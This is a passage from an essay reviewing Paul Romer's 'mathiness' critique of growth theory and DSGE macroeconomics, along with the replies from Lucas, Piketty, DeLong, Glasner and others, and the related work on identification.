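where 1 − G(z) is the share of outside ideas that are better than z. A low β therefore delays growth by roughly ln(α/β)/α years. Making β ten times smaller adds only about 58 years to the wait. The table compares growth in year 300 under the two formulas, with α at 0.04, θ at 0.5 and the outside ideas following a Pareto distribution that starts at the best initial productivity.

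| β | Toy formula | Lucas and Moll's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.90% | 2.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| 0.0000001 | below 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 0.000000001 | below 0.001% | 0.02% |

In the third row, the average person waits ten million years for an outside idea, which comes to 30 ideas a year in a country of 300 million people, but growth still reaches half its long-run rate by year 300. The last row is the only one in which growth has hardly begun by then. Romer's theorem holds, but a reader who knew only the theorem might think the model needs far more innovation than it does. Lucas and Moll's sentence would have been true if they had written "very low" instead of "arbitrarily low" and added "eventually". Surprisingly, they did not make these changes, although Romer reports that he and others told them about the problem before the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper.

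They also concluded from the same limit that, because β "does not affect the growth rate", diffusion rather than innovation is in this sense the engine of growth. But β measures only how often new ideas arrive, which is one feature of innovation. If the outside source has no Pareto tail of its own, growth dies out, so the alternative still needs an inexhaustible stock of ideas, but places it outside the economy. When growth continues from a finite start, its rate is α multiplied by a number that measures how thick the tail of outside ideas is, so better outside ideas make growth permanently faster.

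Lucas and Moll also describe a model by Erzo Luttmer that gives innovation a larger role. Small random shocks to each person's productivity replace the outside source, and the growth rate is σ·√(2α), where σ is the size of the shocks. Halving the shocks halves growth, and growth falls smoothly to zero as the shocks do. The claim that diffusion is the engine of growth thus depends on how a theorist models innovation.

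### Net and gross saving in Piketty and Zucman

Romer's last and mildest example is *Capital is Back* (2014), a study of wealth in rich countries since 1700 by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. They cite the standard result that the ratio of wealth to income equals s/g in the long run, where s is the saving rate and g is the growth rate. If s stays fixed and g falls by half, the ratio doubles. They note that s and income are net, so both exclude what a country spends on replacing worn-out capital. In gross terms the formula is s/(g + δ), where δ is the rate of depreciation.

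Romer, who credits the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith with the point, showed what the net version takes for granted. Let net saving be 10 per cent, depreciation 3 per cent, and let growth fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent. The ratio of wealth to net income rises from 3.33 to 6.67. But more wealth means more depreciation, so to keep net saving at 10 per cent people must raise their gross saving from 18 to 25 per cent of gross income. The doubling has three parts:

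- Slower growth, with the gross saving rate unchanged, multiplies the ratio of wealth to gross income by 1.33.
- The rise in the gross saving rate multiplies it by a further 1.38.
- The last factor is 1.09, because gross income has grown relative to net income.

Their product is 2. If people had instead kept their gross saving rate at 18 per cent, the ratio of wealth to net income would have risen to about 4.6, an increase of 38 per cent. The assumption of fixed net saving becomes stranger as growth slows. Romer's appendix gives the gross saving rate as s(g + δ)/(g + δs), where s is the net saving rate, g the growth rate and δ the depreciation rate. At zero growth this equals 1, so people would have to save their entire gross income, all of it to replace worn-out capital.

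This is a good reason to doubt predictions about very low growth, but a weak case of mathiness. Piketty and Zucman's formula is correct, and they said which definitions it uses and how it changes under alternative definitions. Romer praised the clarity of their data and empirical analysis but complained that they gave the theory in less detail, perhaps because readers no longer expect theory to be serious. He did not identify a sentence of theirs that the equation fails to support.

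Romer asked Brad DeLong why he had not endorsed this example. DeLong answered in *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that Krusell and Smith were the worse offenders. They had written that they did "not quite recognize" the formula s/g, which comes from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's growth models of the 1930s and 1940s. They had also set depreciation at 10 per cent a year, although Piketty's historical estimates for whole economies are between 1 and 2 per cent. In a country whose capital is worth seven years of output, as in France before the First World War, depreciation at 10 per cent would consume 70 per cent of gross output.

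The argument depends on the depreciation rate. With the gross saving rate fixed, a fall in growth from 3 to 1.5 per cent raises the ratio of capital to gross output by 13 per cent if depreciation is 10 per cent, by 23 per cent if it is 5, and by 43 per cent if it is 2. But DeLong used "mathiness" more loosely than Romer did, since a depreciation rate that is far too high is a mistake rather than a faulty inference. In a 2015 revision, Krusell and Smith halved their rate to 5 per cent and changed their description of how much slower growth raises the capital ratio from "only very marginally" to "only modestly". DeLong would have used 2 per cent and written "substantially".

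## The accusation of academic politics and the replies to it

Romer explained the sentences he criticised by saying that their authors were defending price-taking out of loyalty to a group. This claim about motive needs evidence separate from his claims about logic, because a faulty sentence does not show why its author wrote it. Lucas and Moll's phrase "observationally equivalent" needs the same correction whether they chose it out of loyalty or in haste.

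Romer began by contrasting science with politics. He argued that scientists can eventually agree because they converge on true statements. Politicians have to reach a decision whether or not anyone agrees, so they gain by exaggerating the differences between factions, and vague, evocative words suit them better than precise ones. Romer called this behavior *academic politics* when scholars engage in it. When he announced the paper, he added that lasting disagreement gives each academic camp a distinct identity and is a sign that somebody in the discussion has not accepted the norms of science.

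Romer's article contains little direct evidence of motive. He pointed out that growth theorists had failed to agree for two decades, and that McGrattan and Prescott never explain why they prefer a price-taking model that doesn't show how prices are set to a market-power model that does. Loyalty is only one possible reason for this gap in their argument. Long disagreement is also to be expected in a field where the data rarely settle disputes.

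### Stigler, Friedman and monopolistic competition

Romer traced the loyalty to the University of Chicago. In *Protecting the Norms of Science in Economics* (2015), he argued that the Chicago economists George Stigler and Milton Friedman had campaigned against Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition for political reasons. They believed the Great Depression had created a demand for active government that threatened individual freedom, and that Chamberlin's and Keynes's theories both fed that demand. In a later post, which Equitable Growth excerpted, he wrote that the two had divided the work, with Friedman taking on Keynes and Stigler taking on Chamberlin.

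Romer reduced Friedman's essay on method to a syllogism: better theories have more unrealistic assumptions; perfect competition has more unrealistic assumptions than monopolistic competition; therefore perfect competition is the better theory. Stated this baldly, the first premise would favour any absurd theory over any sensible one, and it is hard to believe that many economists held it in that form.

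DeLong, writing for Equitable Growth, thought Romer was more right than wrong. He guessed that Stigler expected economists who learned about imperfect markets to recommend antitrust and Keynesian policies without allowing for government failure. In DeLong's account, Stigler therefore thought it safer to make them assume perfect competition, a false assumption that would lead them to the policies he thought right. DeLong called this a "Noble Lie".

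David Glasner, an economist who writes the blog Uneasy Money, offered a more mundane explanation in the comments under *In Defense of Stigler* (2015). He recalled that Stigler's published objection to monopolistic competition was that testable implications were hard to derive from it. Glasner allowed that Romer might be right about a deeper bias, but said this was speculation.

Even if Romer was right about Stigler's motive, Lucas and Prescott did not necessarily share it half a century later. Romer himself wrote that, whatever was true in the past, the fight was now over academic identity. In Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, the economist Joshua Gans looked for the political link in the accused papers and found little evidence of it. He noted that Lucas and Moll assume away market power but still favour using taxes to boost growth, which is an odd conclusion for anyone continuing Stigler's campaign.

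### Feynman integrity

In August 2015 Romer named two ways of doing science. He set out the first in *Feynman Integrity*, drawing on a graduation speech in which the physicist Richard Feynman asked scientists to report everything they know of that might invalidate their results, including facts that disagree with their theory. He took the second, in *Stigler Conviction vs. Feynman Integrity*, from a 1955 essay in which Stigler described the successful inventor of a theory as "more a warrior against ignorance than a scholar among ideas". Stigler wrote that such a person subordinates all other truths to the acceptance of his own.

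Romer believed that Lucas began with Feynman integrity and gradually shifted to Stigler conviction. He conjectured that Lucas and his allies mistook the hostility of economists such as Solow for a sign that departments like MIT would never accept their ideas. They united against their critics, although MIT's doctoral programme soon took up those ideas. Lucas then moved to Chicago, where Stigler dominated.

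Glasner reread Stigler's essay and concluded that Romer had misunderstood it. Stigler was describing, with some irony, how economists get their colleagues to notice a new idea. His examples of "the techniques of the huckster" included William Stanley Jevons, who gave 197 of his book's 267 pages to his own ideas on utility, and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who published a whole volume of replies to his critics. Neither man hid anything, and I think Glasner has the better argument, though Stigler's list of techniques includes "inflated claims", which Feynman would not have allowed.

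By Feynman's standard, which is useful without the history, Lucas and Moll should have added the missing qualification to "observationally equivalent". Some of Lucas's defenders did not dispute this. Luis Garicano, arguing with Romer on Twitter, agreed that the assumption about the model's bounded version "should have been transparently laid out", but said Lucas was less guilty of mathiness than 99 per cent of his peers. Glasner, in *Romer v. Lucas* (2015), said he did not know the mathematics in dispute, but that Lucas should have disclosed any assumption he knew his argument depended on. Glasner considered the lapse a misdemeanour.

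Romer took Garicano's remark as the excuse that everybody does it. He had heard the same in private from sympathisers of the "freshwater" economists, the school associated with Chicago and Minnesota. According to an excerpt in Equitable Growth, these sympathisers agreed that Lucas and Moll had strategically held back some properties of their model, but replied that readers should beware. Romer acknowledged that he could not name the people he had talked to and that someone else might have summarised the conversations differently.

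The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib, thought Romer had misunderstood Garicano. Sumner argued that saying we are all sinners, and that Lucas sins less than most, does not defend sin. Nick Rowe added in the comments that "the other side does it too" does not excuse a practice, but is a good reply to someone who says that only one side does it. Romer did say something close to that, and to support it he would have needed to compare freshwater papers with a sample of others. He asked Garicano for examples from outside the camp. Garicano told him to pick an average paper in game theory, but neither of them did a count.

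### The market for lemons

Romer's prediction of what mathiness will do to economics does not depend on anyone's motives. He took it from the theory of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, or "lemon". They offer a price that reflects the average car, so owners of sound cars don't sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and buyers then offer even less.

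The argument about cars also applies to articles with mathematics in them. Suppose a sound article is worth ten hours of a reader's time, a mathy one is worth nothing, and either takes three hours to work through. If nine in ten articles are sound, the average article is worth nine hours and reading is worthwhile. If only two in ten are sound, the average is worth two hours, and a sensible reader skips them all, including the sound ones. Reading is worthwhile only if more than three in ten are sound.

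Once readers have stopped checking, authors get no reward for the extra work of tying every word to an equation. Careful authors then cut corners or give up on theory, so the share of sound work falls further and readers have even less reason to come back. This is why Romer thought that a little mathiness does local, temporary damage, while a lot of it could do permanent damage. At the end of this process only mathiness is left, which takes little effort to produce and may survive as entertainment.

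As evidence that growth theory may already have reached this point, he cited the unnoticed slip in Lucas's 2009 proof and the decision to publish Lucas and Moll's claim uncorrected. Similarly, a journal once rejected an article by Gans because it relied on a published theorem whose proof turned out to be wrong, yet nobody ever retracted or qualified the original paper. But Gans also remembered that his adviser, Paul Milgrom, wouldn't let him use a common shortcut until he could justify it, and that he found the justification in a footnote of Romer's. He concluded that the spread of mathiness was "something worth testing".

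One weakness of the comparison with cars is that a buyer who gets a lemon can do little to warn the next one, whereas authors sign their articles and a single reader who finds a flaw can tell everybody, as Romer did. The market collapses only if such warnings don't hurt the author's reputation. Romer recalled that they used to, but thought this had changed. Noah Smith disagreed on his blog, Noahpinion, suggesting that loose argument is a privilege of famous old economists, and that the bright young ones disapprove and ignore it, so its only effect is to make the journals longer.

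In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer proposed a rule to make papers easier to check. Economists should presume that a paper needs no mathematical theory, and an author who wants to include some should have to show what it adds and present it clearly enough for readers to spot-check the words against the equations. If the mathematics is unreadable and the author says "read my words", the paper should not include it.

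### Eriksson's nonsense equation

The lemons argument assumes that readers have trouble telling good mathematics from bad. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, tested this directly in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 50 cents each. He asked for people with experience of reading research, and all reported a postgraduate degree (88 per cent a master's, the rest a doctorate).

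Every participant read the abstracts of two real, well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food-sharing among the Meriam of the Torres Strait islands, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the food-sharing abstract for half the participants and to the employment abstract for the other half. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

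He then subtracted each person's rating of the untouched abstract from the rating of the altered one. The table gives the average difference by field of degree, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from his means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
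| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspected that a lack of mathematical training explained the effect, but he had not tested this, and the groups may differ in other ways. The sample also included only sixteen people from medicine, too few to say much about that field.

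These results support one step of Romer's argument but fit poorly with another. Many readers could not recognise nonsense, as he supposed. But they gave the abstract with the equation a higher mark instead of discounting it, so an author facing such readers would be tempted to add bad mathematics long before any market collapsed. The scientifically trained readers did not clearly mark the nonsense down. How far this applies to growth theory is uncertain, because Eriksson did not separate economists from other social scientists, and a stray equation in an abstract is a much cruder fault than a proof that fails to support its author's summary.

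### A mixed bag, or ordinary competition

Smith first thought Romer's five examples had little in common, since hand-waving, dubious definitions, bad assumptions and algebraic errors "are all very different things". He still thought Romer was on to something, but that the problem was much wider than the habits of a few rivals, because macroeconomists in general use mathematics more to tell stories than to predict anything they could measure. Even human capital, one of Romer's examples of good practice, is hard to measure, since nobody can buy or sell it separately from the person who has it. Romer replied that this kind of resignation had made him suspect a lemons market.

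Gans doubted that politics was needed to explain the problem outside macroeconomics. Theorists compete for limited space in the top journals, which favours big papers with big implications over the slow work of getting details right. That competition would produce loose links between words and equations in every camp, even if theorists felt no loyalty to their camp.

Andolfatto thought there was little to explain. He regarded price-taking as one of several ways to determine prices in a model, chosen for convenience. He thought the choice did not determine policy conclusions, because price-taking economies can need government intervention and economies with monopolistic competition can be efficient. He suspected that Romer was simply frustrated that his ideas had not displaced rival ones, and he himself saw "a healthy clash of ideas".

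Andolfatto's main target was DeLong, whose *Putting Economic Models in Their Place* had accused economists of presenting what is true in one narrow class of models as true of the world. DeLong described "paper after paper" concluding from such models that governments could do nothing useful in a slump. Andolfatto replied that the only economists DeLong cited were writing in the 1930s, before the models in question existed. He listed five articles from a recent issue of the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, a freshwater journal, with titles such as "Optimal Taxation with Home Production". Five titles are weak evidence, though still more than DeLong had offered for his claim.

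Simon Wren-Lewis, a British macroeconomist, supported Romer on his blog Mainly Macro and saw a parallel in his own field. Some economists refuse to assume that prices are slow to change, however strong the evidence, until someone can derive the slowness from the decisions of individual firms. Wren-Lewis did not object to such derivations and said that most economists who build models this way use them sensibly. He worried that a strict demand for derivations lets economists in a school of thought dismiss awkward facts, perhaps because their models support a policy they like. This version of the charge is easier to test than Romer's, because a critic doesn't need to know the economists' motives to check which evidence they reject.

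### Calls to exclude people

In his post on the norms of science, Romer argued that scientists can trust one another only if they keep out people who argue like politicians. He called a dishonest article a "Willie Horton" paper, after a notorious attack advertisement from the 1988 American presidential election, and held that publishing even one should be grounds for shunning its author, however good the author's other work. He insisted that economists should never be excluded for their beliefs, so those who think perfect competition is the better model of innovation should stay in the discussion, provided they argue honestly.

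Romer proposed starting with what he called simple questions of fact. Is a given mathematical argument correct? Do the author's words convey what it shows? Does the author use a term to mean the opposite of what most readers will assume, and then defend it by claiming a private definition? These are good questions, though the case of Lucas and Moll suggests that they aren't always simple. But even if a paper failed on every one, the answers wouldn't show whether its author had been careless or deceitful, and the penalty Romer had in mind depends on that distinction.

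The macroeconomist Stephen Williamson titled his reply "Don't get mathy with me, or I'll give you a good shunning", according to Mike Norman Economics. Sumner advised people to "shun the paper, not the person". Readers had wrongly accused him of dishonesty more than once, and he was sure that a hostile reader could find at least one post among his thousands to discredit him with. He thought Lucas and Prescott would survive a shunning because they had Nobel prizes, but people with unusual views and less standing might not. Sumner also thought it telling that Romer had taken Rowe for a hard-line believer in perfect competition, when Rowe had used monopolistic competition in his work for 30 years.

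David Hugh-Jones, in *On excluding people from science* (2015), agreed that science has norms that need defending, but objected to calling bad faith "the norms of politics", since political debate at its best is much better than that. The political economist Matthew Watson questioned the premise that persistent disagreement is a symptom of bad faith, because economists may differ about what economic institutions are for. His objection is fair for disagreements about policy, but less convincing for mathematical questions such as whether a limit exists.

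Romer had predicted that people would openly defend the papers if he was wrong and anonymously attack his character if he was right. When anonymous attacks came, he grew more confident. But anonymous abuse follows almost any public quarrel, whoever is right, so it should have raised his confidence very little. Andolfatto also defended Lucas under his own name, which by Romer's test counts against Romer. In the same post, Romer agreed with Vollrath that his own motives were irrelevant to whether the papers were faulty, and the same is true of Lucas's and Prescott's motives.

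### Joan Robinson and the measurement of capital

Romer opened his article with an older example of academic politics. He wrote that Solow was doing science in 1956, while the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson was waging a political "campaign against capital and the aggregate production function". He ended the article by asking where economics would be if her mathiness had swamped Solow's mathematics.

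Robinson objected that an economy's machines, buildings and stocks cannot in general be added up into a single quantity K. They have no common physical unit, so economists add up their values, which depend on the rate of profit. For example, a machine that will yield 110 in one year and a cask of wine that will yield 121 in two are each worth 100 today if the rate of profit is 10 per cent. At 20 per cent the machine is worth about 92 and the wine 84, while at zero the wine is worth more than the machine. Which of them is "more capital" therefore depends on the rate of profit. A theory that explains the rate of profit by the marginal product of K is circular, because K cannot be measured without already having a rate of profit.

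Robinson's side won this argument. Paul Samuelson, who had defended the standard view along with Solow, conceded the point in 1966, as Naked Keynesianism and other critics of Romer noted. In a 2020 Econlib post, *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt*, David Henderson quoted the historian Mark Blaug's description of Samuelson's "declaration of unconditional surrender". Henderson has no sympathy for Robinson's politics, which he calls almost Communist, but he complained that Romer had attributed her views to academic politics without evidence and never asked whether she was right.

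John Kay, in *Beware “mathiness”*, remembered the opposite outcome: Solow won easily because he had specified his models and data with care. Both accounts are partly right. Solow's model has only one good, so there is nothing to aggregate and his reasoning is sound within the model. The difficulty arises when economists apply the model to a country with thousands of kinds of equipment, as most still do because they find it useful.

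That step is the link between theory and observation that Romer had praised in Solow. INET's *What Even Famous Mainstream Economists Miss About the Cambridge Capital Controversies* argues that the link is weaker than it looks. In 1957 Solow fitted a production function to American data and remarked on how well it fitted. Anwar Shaikh showed in 1974 that a close fit was almost guaranteed, because output in the national accounts equals wages plus profits by definition. If the shares of wages and profits in output stay roughly constant, the data will fit a standard production function whether or not one exists.

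Still, "capital" is not as empty a term as "location", since statisticians can at least put a price on capital goods such as lathes. But Romer did not identify any statement of Robinson's that her mathematics fails to support. She was right on the central question of logic, and his accusation against her concerns only her motives.

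## The 2016 critique of unobserved shocks and deference in macroeconomics

A year after the quarrel over growth theory, Romer turned to macroeconomics, the study of booms, slumps and inflation. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, Romer (2016) argued that the field had gone backwards for more than three decades. He objected to estimates that seem to come from data but depend on assumptions buried in the equations, and to a reverence for famous economists that he thought kept their colleagues from pointing this out. His earlier objection to the growth papers had been that they contained sentences their equations did not support.

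### Phlogiston, trolls and gremlins

The field's standard tool is the *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, an artificial economy that economists solve on a computer. It is dynamic because its households and firms plan ahead, and stochastic because random disturbances, called shocks, repeatedly disrupt their plans. "General equilibrium" means the economist works out all the markets together instead of one at a time. Without shocks the model economy would settle into steady growth, so every boom or slump in it starts with a shock.

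The first influential model of this kind, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1982, has one kind of shock, to technology. Economists measure technology by Solow's residual, so if output falls by 3 per cent while labour and capital each fall by 1 per cent, measured technology falls by 2 per cent. Romer called this residual "phlogiston", after the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. He knew of no evidence from individual firms for sudden losses of technology, and no sensible explanation of what such a loss would be. An unnamed correspondent told him about asking Prescott, at a student's oral examination, what these shocks were. Prescott tensed up and growled, "They're that traffic out there." In this model, money affects prices but not output.

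Later modellers added more shocks and made prices and wages slow to adjust, so that money could affect output. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published the best-known of these models in 2007. It uses seven data series on the American economy and has seven shocks. Romer gave such shocks new names. A "troll" randomly changes everyone's wages, a "gremlin" randomly changes prices, "aether" alters investors' willingness to take risks, and "caloric" makes people want less leisure.

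These names are funny but a little unfair, since every statistical model has an error term that nobody observes. The problem is drawing conclusions from the label on the error, as McGrattan and Prescott did with "location". Romer quoted a footnote from a later paper in which Smets, Wouters and a colleague responded to critics who had called the model's wage and price shocks implausibly large. They wrote that these shocks shrink considerably once the model also allows shocks to people's preferences. Suppose hours fall while wages rise. The cause may be workers pushing up their pay (the troll) or people wanting more time off (less caloric). A government might want to act in the first case and has no reason to in the second, but figures for hours and wages alone fit both.

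### The Volcker disinflation

Romer's main evidence that monetary policy affects the economy is what happened after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. The Fed soon raised the real federal funds rate (the interest rate on loans between banks, minus inflation) from about zero to about 5 per cent. Two recessions followed. In the first, output fell by 2.2 per cent and unemployment rose from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent. In the second, output fell by 2.9 per cent and unemployment rose from 7.2 to 10.8 per cent. Inflation fell and stayed down. Fed officials had expected their new procedures to raise the rate and dampen inflation, so the order of events fits their intentions.

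Smets and Wouters used data that include these years, yet concluded that "monetary policy shocks" explain only a small fraction of the movements in output and inflation. Romer took this to mean that money hardly matters in their model. But such a shock in the model is a departure from the Fed's usual rule for responding to inflation and output. A central bank that never departed from its rule would produce no shocks, even if the rule were all that kept inflation under control. Romer therefore moved from a claim about shocks to a claim about monetary policy in general, the kind of slippage he had criticised in others. He could answer that Volcker broke with the old rule, so a model with one fixed rule should record his policy as a series of shocks. Even so, one dramatic episode can account for a small share of the variation over several decades.

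Leading DSGE modellers did not dispute the history. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, listed the recession of the early 1980s among the reasons economists lost enthusiasm for models like Kydland and Prescott's. They also estimated the effects of an unexpected cut in interest rates, using American data up to 2008. Output, consumption and investment rise gradually and then fall back, while inflation rises a little. The general pattern held up well when they repeated the calculation 700 times with different starting dates and numbers of lags. These estimates also rest on an assumption, which they state openly, that a policy shock does not affect output or inflation at once. Studies that instead track interest-rate futures around central bank announcements reach broadly the same conclusions.

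### Why prices and quantities are not enough

Romer's most important argument is about *identification*, which is whether data could, even in principle, be used to distinguish one value of a parameter from another. The standard example is a market with a demand curve and a supply curve.

Suppose an analyst records the price p and the quantity q of fish sold on thousands of days. The price averages 4 and the quantity 8, each has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. She assumes that the daily shocks to demand and supply are normally distributed and unrelated to each other. She wants to find b, the amount by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1. Let d be the amount by which supply rises. Apart from constants, the demand shock is q + bp and the supply shock is q − dp. The covariance between them is

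var(q) + (b − d)·cov(p, q) − bd·var(p) = 1 − bd.

It has to be zero, so bd = 1. She can work out the product of the two slopes from the data, but not either slope on its own. To find them, she has to assume something about one of the curves.

| Her assumption | Supply curve | Demand curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers offer nothing at a price of 0 | q = 2p | q = 10 − 0.5p |
| Sellers offer nothing until the price reaches 2 | q = 4(p − 2) | q = 9 − 0.25p |

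Both rows imply the same pattern of prices and quantities, so more days of data would not help her choose between them. Yet a price rise of 2 reduces purchases by 1 unit in the first row and by half a unit in the second. She needs information from outside the table of prices, such as a record of a storm that kept the boats in harbour without changing demand for fish. The storm shifts the supply curve but not the demand curve, so the resulting changes in price and quantity trace out the demand curve.

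Romer did the same exercise with invented data on wages and hours. His software returned an error when he tried to estimate both the supply and demand curves. It produced one estimate when he assumed that the supply curve was vertical and a different one when he assumed that it passed through the origin. He called such an assumption a "fact with unknown truth value", because the estimation treats it as known but does not test whether it is true.

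The problem grows with the number of variables. If each of m variables can depend on all the others, there are m(m − 1) slopes and m constants, or m² parameters. Romer allowed for shocks that are related to one another in unknown ways, which leaves only the variables' m averages, and so m equations, to determine the parameters. With the seven variables of the Smets–Wouters model, there are 49 parameters and 7 equations, so 42 values must come from somewhere else. If people's expectations also affect what they do, the number of parameters doubles to 98, and 91 values must come from somewhere else.

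These figures describe a system that uses neither economic theory nor information about how the variables move over time, whereas Smets and Wouters used both. The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi (2022) report in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* that the Smets-Wouters model has 59 parameters, of which economists estimate 36, fix 5 in advance and derive the other 18. So Romer's count exaggerates how many numbers the modellers had to supply by hand. But the theory that links the parameters also consists of assumptions, and Romer thought the untested facts were hidden there.

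### Assumptions inside the mathematics

To show how this happens, Romer derived a labour supply curve from the choices of an imaginary worker. Her dislike of working L hours is γ·L^α/α, where α is greater than 1 and γ is a taste that varies at random. At a wage W, she works until W = γ·L^(α−1). Taking logarithms gives

ln L = (ln W − ln γ)/(α − 1).

A paper with this model would typically add that ln γ follows a normal distribution with mean zero. This forces the average supply curve through the origin, one of the two assumptions that had let Romer's software produce an estimate, though it reads like a routine remark about noise. If the mean were μ instead, the curve would have an intercept of −μ/(α − 1), and the estimate of labour demand would change too. Few readers examine assumptions about error terms, and those who did would have no way to argue about the average of something nobody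 has observed.

Economists also supply missing information by *calibration*, setting a parameter to a chosen value, and through *priors*, probability distributions that describe which values they consider plausible before looking at the data. In the fish market, let p₀ be the price at which sellers start to sell. Since d = 8/(4 − p₀) and bd = 1, it follows that b = (4 − p₀)/8. If the analyst's prior for p₀ is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then even with unlimited data her estimate of b will be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.025. If she centres the prior on 2, she gets 0.25 with the same apparent precision. A reader might notice that she had learned nothing about p₀ from the data, but would probably think that she had used them to measure b.

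Romer said he understood this only when he read the manual for Dynare, the software that Smets and Wouters used. The manual lists help with identification as an advantage of priors, but the words "identify" and "identification" do not appear in Smets and Wouters's 2007 article. Romer pointed out that specialists already knew of the problem, and cited two papers showing that the data do not identify the model without priors. He also quoted Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who wrote that in many cases "what is estimated reflects more the prior of the researcher than the likelihood function". Herbst and Schorfheide (2013) had found that a looser prior improves the fit of the Smets–Wouters model. In another DSGE model, a slight change to the prior drastically altered the estimated importance of news about the future.

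This is the part of the 2016 paper closest to mathiness. When an economist writes that the data show a parameter to be 0.5, but the number came from a prior on something else, the mathematics does not support the claim. The older Keynesian modellers whom Lucas and Thomas Sargent attacked in 1979 had also filled gaps with assumptions, but Romer credited them with doing so openly.

Christiano and colleagues accept much of the premise. They write that many DSGE models are "observationally equivalent with respect to macro data", so economists cannot use national statistics to choose between them, even when the models give different policy advice. They propose using evidence about individual households and firms. For example, a prior that summarises a good survey of how often shops change their prices is no longer a fact with unknown truth value. This works better for some parameters than others.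 In an earlier model, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Charles Evans assumed that people form habits of consumption. They cite support for this from finance and psychology, but they added the assumption to make spending rise gradually after an interest-rate cut, as it does in the data, instead of jumping.

Romer's alternative is natural experiments, such as the episodes that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz picked out of monetary history, and he would throw away most of the data for one clean comparison. Christiano and colleagues reply that no two episodes are the same, and that a central bank considering an untried policy needs a model to judge which of several opposing effects is larger. Economists who combine several small models in their heads also rely on assumptions, but don't write them down. This is a good argument for having a model, but it doesn't show that a particular model's numbers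 can be trusted.

### Deference and string theory

Romer blamed the decline on other economists' deference to Lucas, Prescott and Sargent. In his account, a few talented people earn respect for real contributions, admiration turns into deference, and colleagues work along the lines the leaders recommend. Once the leaders coordinate everyone's work, the field no longer needs agreement with the facts to do so, and evidence gradually stops mattering. He compared macroeconomists to string theorists, using the physicist Lee Smolin's list of seven traits, which includes great self-confidence, a sense of belonging like that of a religion or a political party, and little interest in what outside experts think. String theorists say they cannot collect data at the energies their theory describes. Smolin answered that they had neglected plenty of other unexplained facts, and Romer thought macroeconomists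 had made the same choice.

Romer gave two examples of loyalty. First, in 2003 Lucas endorsed Prescott's calculation that technology shocks cause 84 per cent of the variation in output. John Cochrane had shown that the uncertainty around this figure ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and that other methods gave answers from about 80 per cent down to nothing. Lucas had earlier praised Cochrane's paper for its account of how little economists knew about the effects of money. Second, Sargent and a co-author found that a method Lucas had used in 1980 to support the quantity theory of money fails on later data. They wrote that Lucas had meant to show how his result depended on the monetary policy of the time. Romer found this an implausible reading of what Lucas wrote.

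Romer said that loyalty to Prescott was the only explanation he could see for Lucas's 2003 lecture. But Lucas may simply have believed what he said, or simplified for a large audience. Sticky-price models also spread widely even though Prescott taught that money hardly matters, which suggests that the field did not simply defer to him. Romer did have some personal evidence of deference. For example, a friend of Lucas's told him "you are killing Bob", and some economists agreed with him in private but would not say so publicly. When readers complained that he had named people, Romer replied in *Trouble with Macroeconomics, Update* that this is how science works, and that he had tried to name only Nobel laureates and Smets and Wouters.

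If young economists were following revered leaders, their dissertations should show it. In *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, Reis (2017) looked at eight recent macroeconomists whom the editors of the *Review of Economic Studies* had chosen to present their work in Europe. He found that none of them fit the critics' picture of macroeconomists who ignore banks, inequality and evidence. Arlene Wong used household data to show that mostly young people change their spending when interest rates move, because they take out or refinance mortgages. Luigi Bocola built a DSGE model of the Italian crisis in which banks hold government debt. Martin Beraja worked on identification, looking for ways to judge a policy when the data cannot settle some features of the economy. Reis also went through an issue of the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, in which one article used two billion retail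 transactions to study when people pay in cash.

Although the eight job-market stars are not a random sample, they show what leading departments reward, and that counts against Romer's account of conformity. They are weaker evidence about the models he criticised. Reis summarised Romer as saying that identification is a perennial challenge for the social sciences, but this leaves out Romer's accusation that macroeconomists conceal the problem.

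### Two checks on the Smets–Wouters model

McDonald and Shalizi set economic theory aside and asked whether the Smets–Wouters model performs well as a statistical model. They fitted it to the first 200 quarters of American data from 1956 to 2018 and tested its forecasts on the last 51.

McDonald and Shalizi first checked whether anyone could learn the model's parameters from data if the model were exactly true. They generated artificial data from the model, estimated it again on between 100 and 1,100 quarters of those data (25 to 275 years), and forecast the next 1,000 quarters. They repeated this 100 times, starting each search for the parameters at the true values to make the search easier. Forecasts improved until the model had about 100 years of data, then stopped improving while still worse than those from the true parameters. Many parameters were estimated well, but the estimates of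 one that governs how labour supply responds to wages were about 93 per cent too low. The data contained almost no information about another, which links wages to past inflation. Over samples of this length the estimated parameters even seemed to fit better than the true ones, and they calculated that it would take some 12,000 years of data before the true parameters fitted better.

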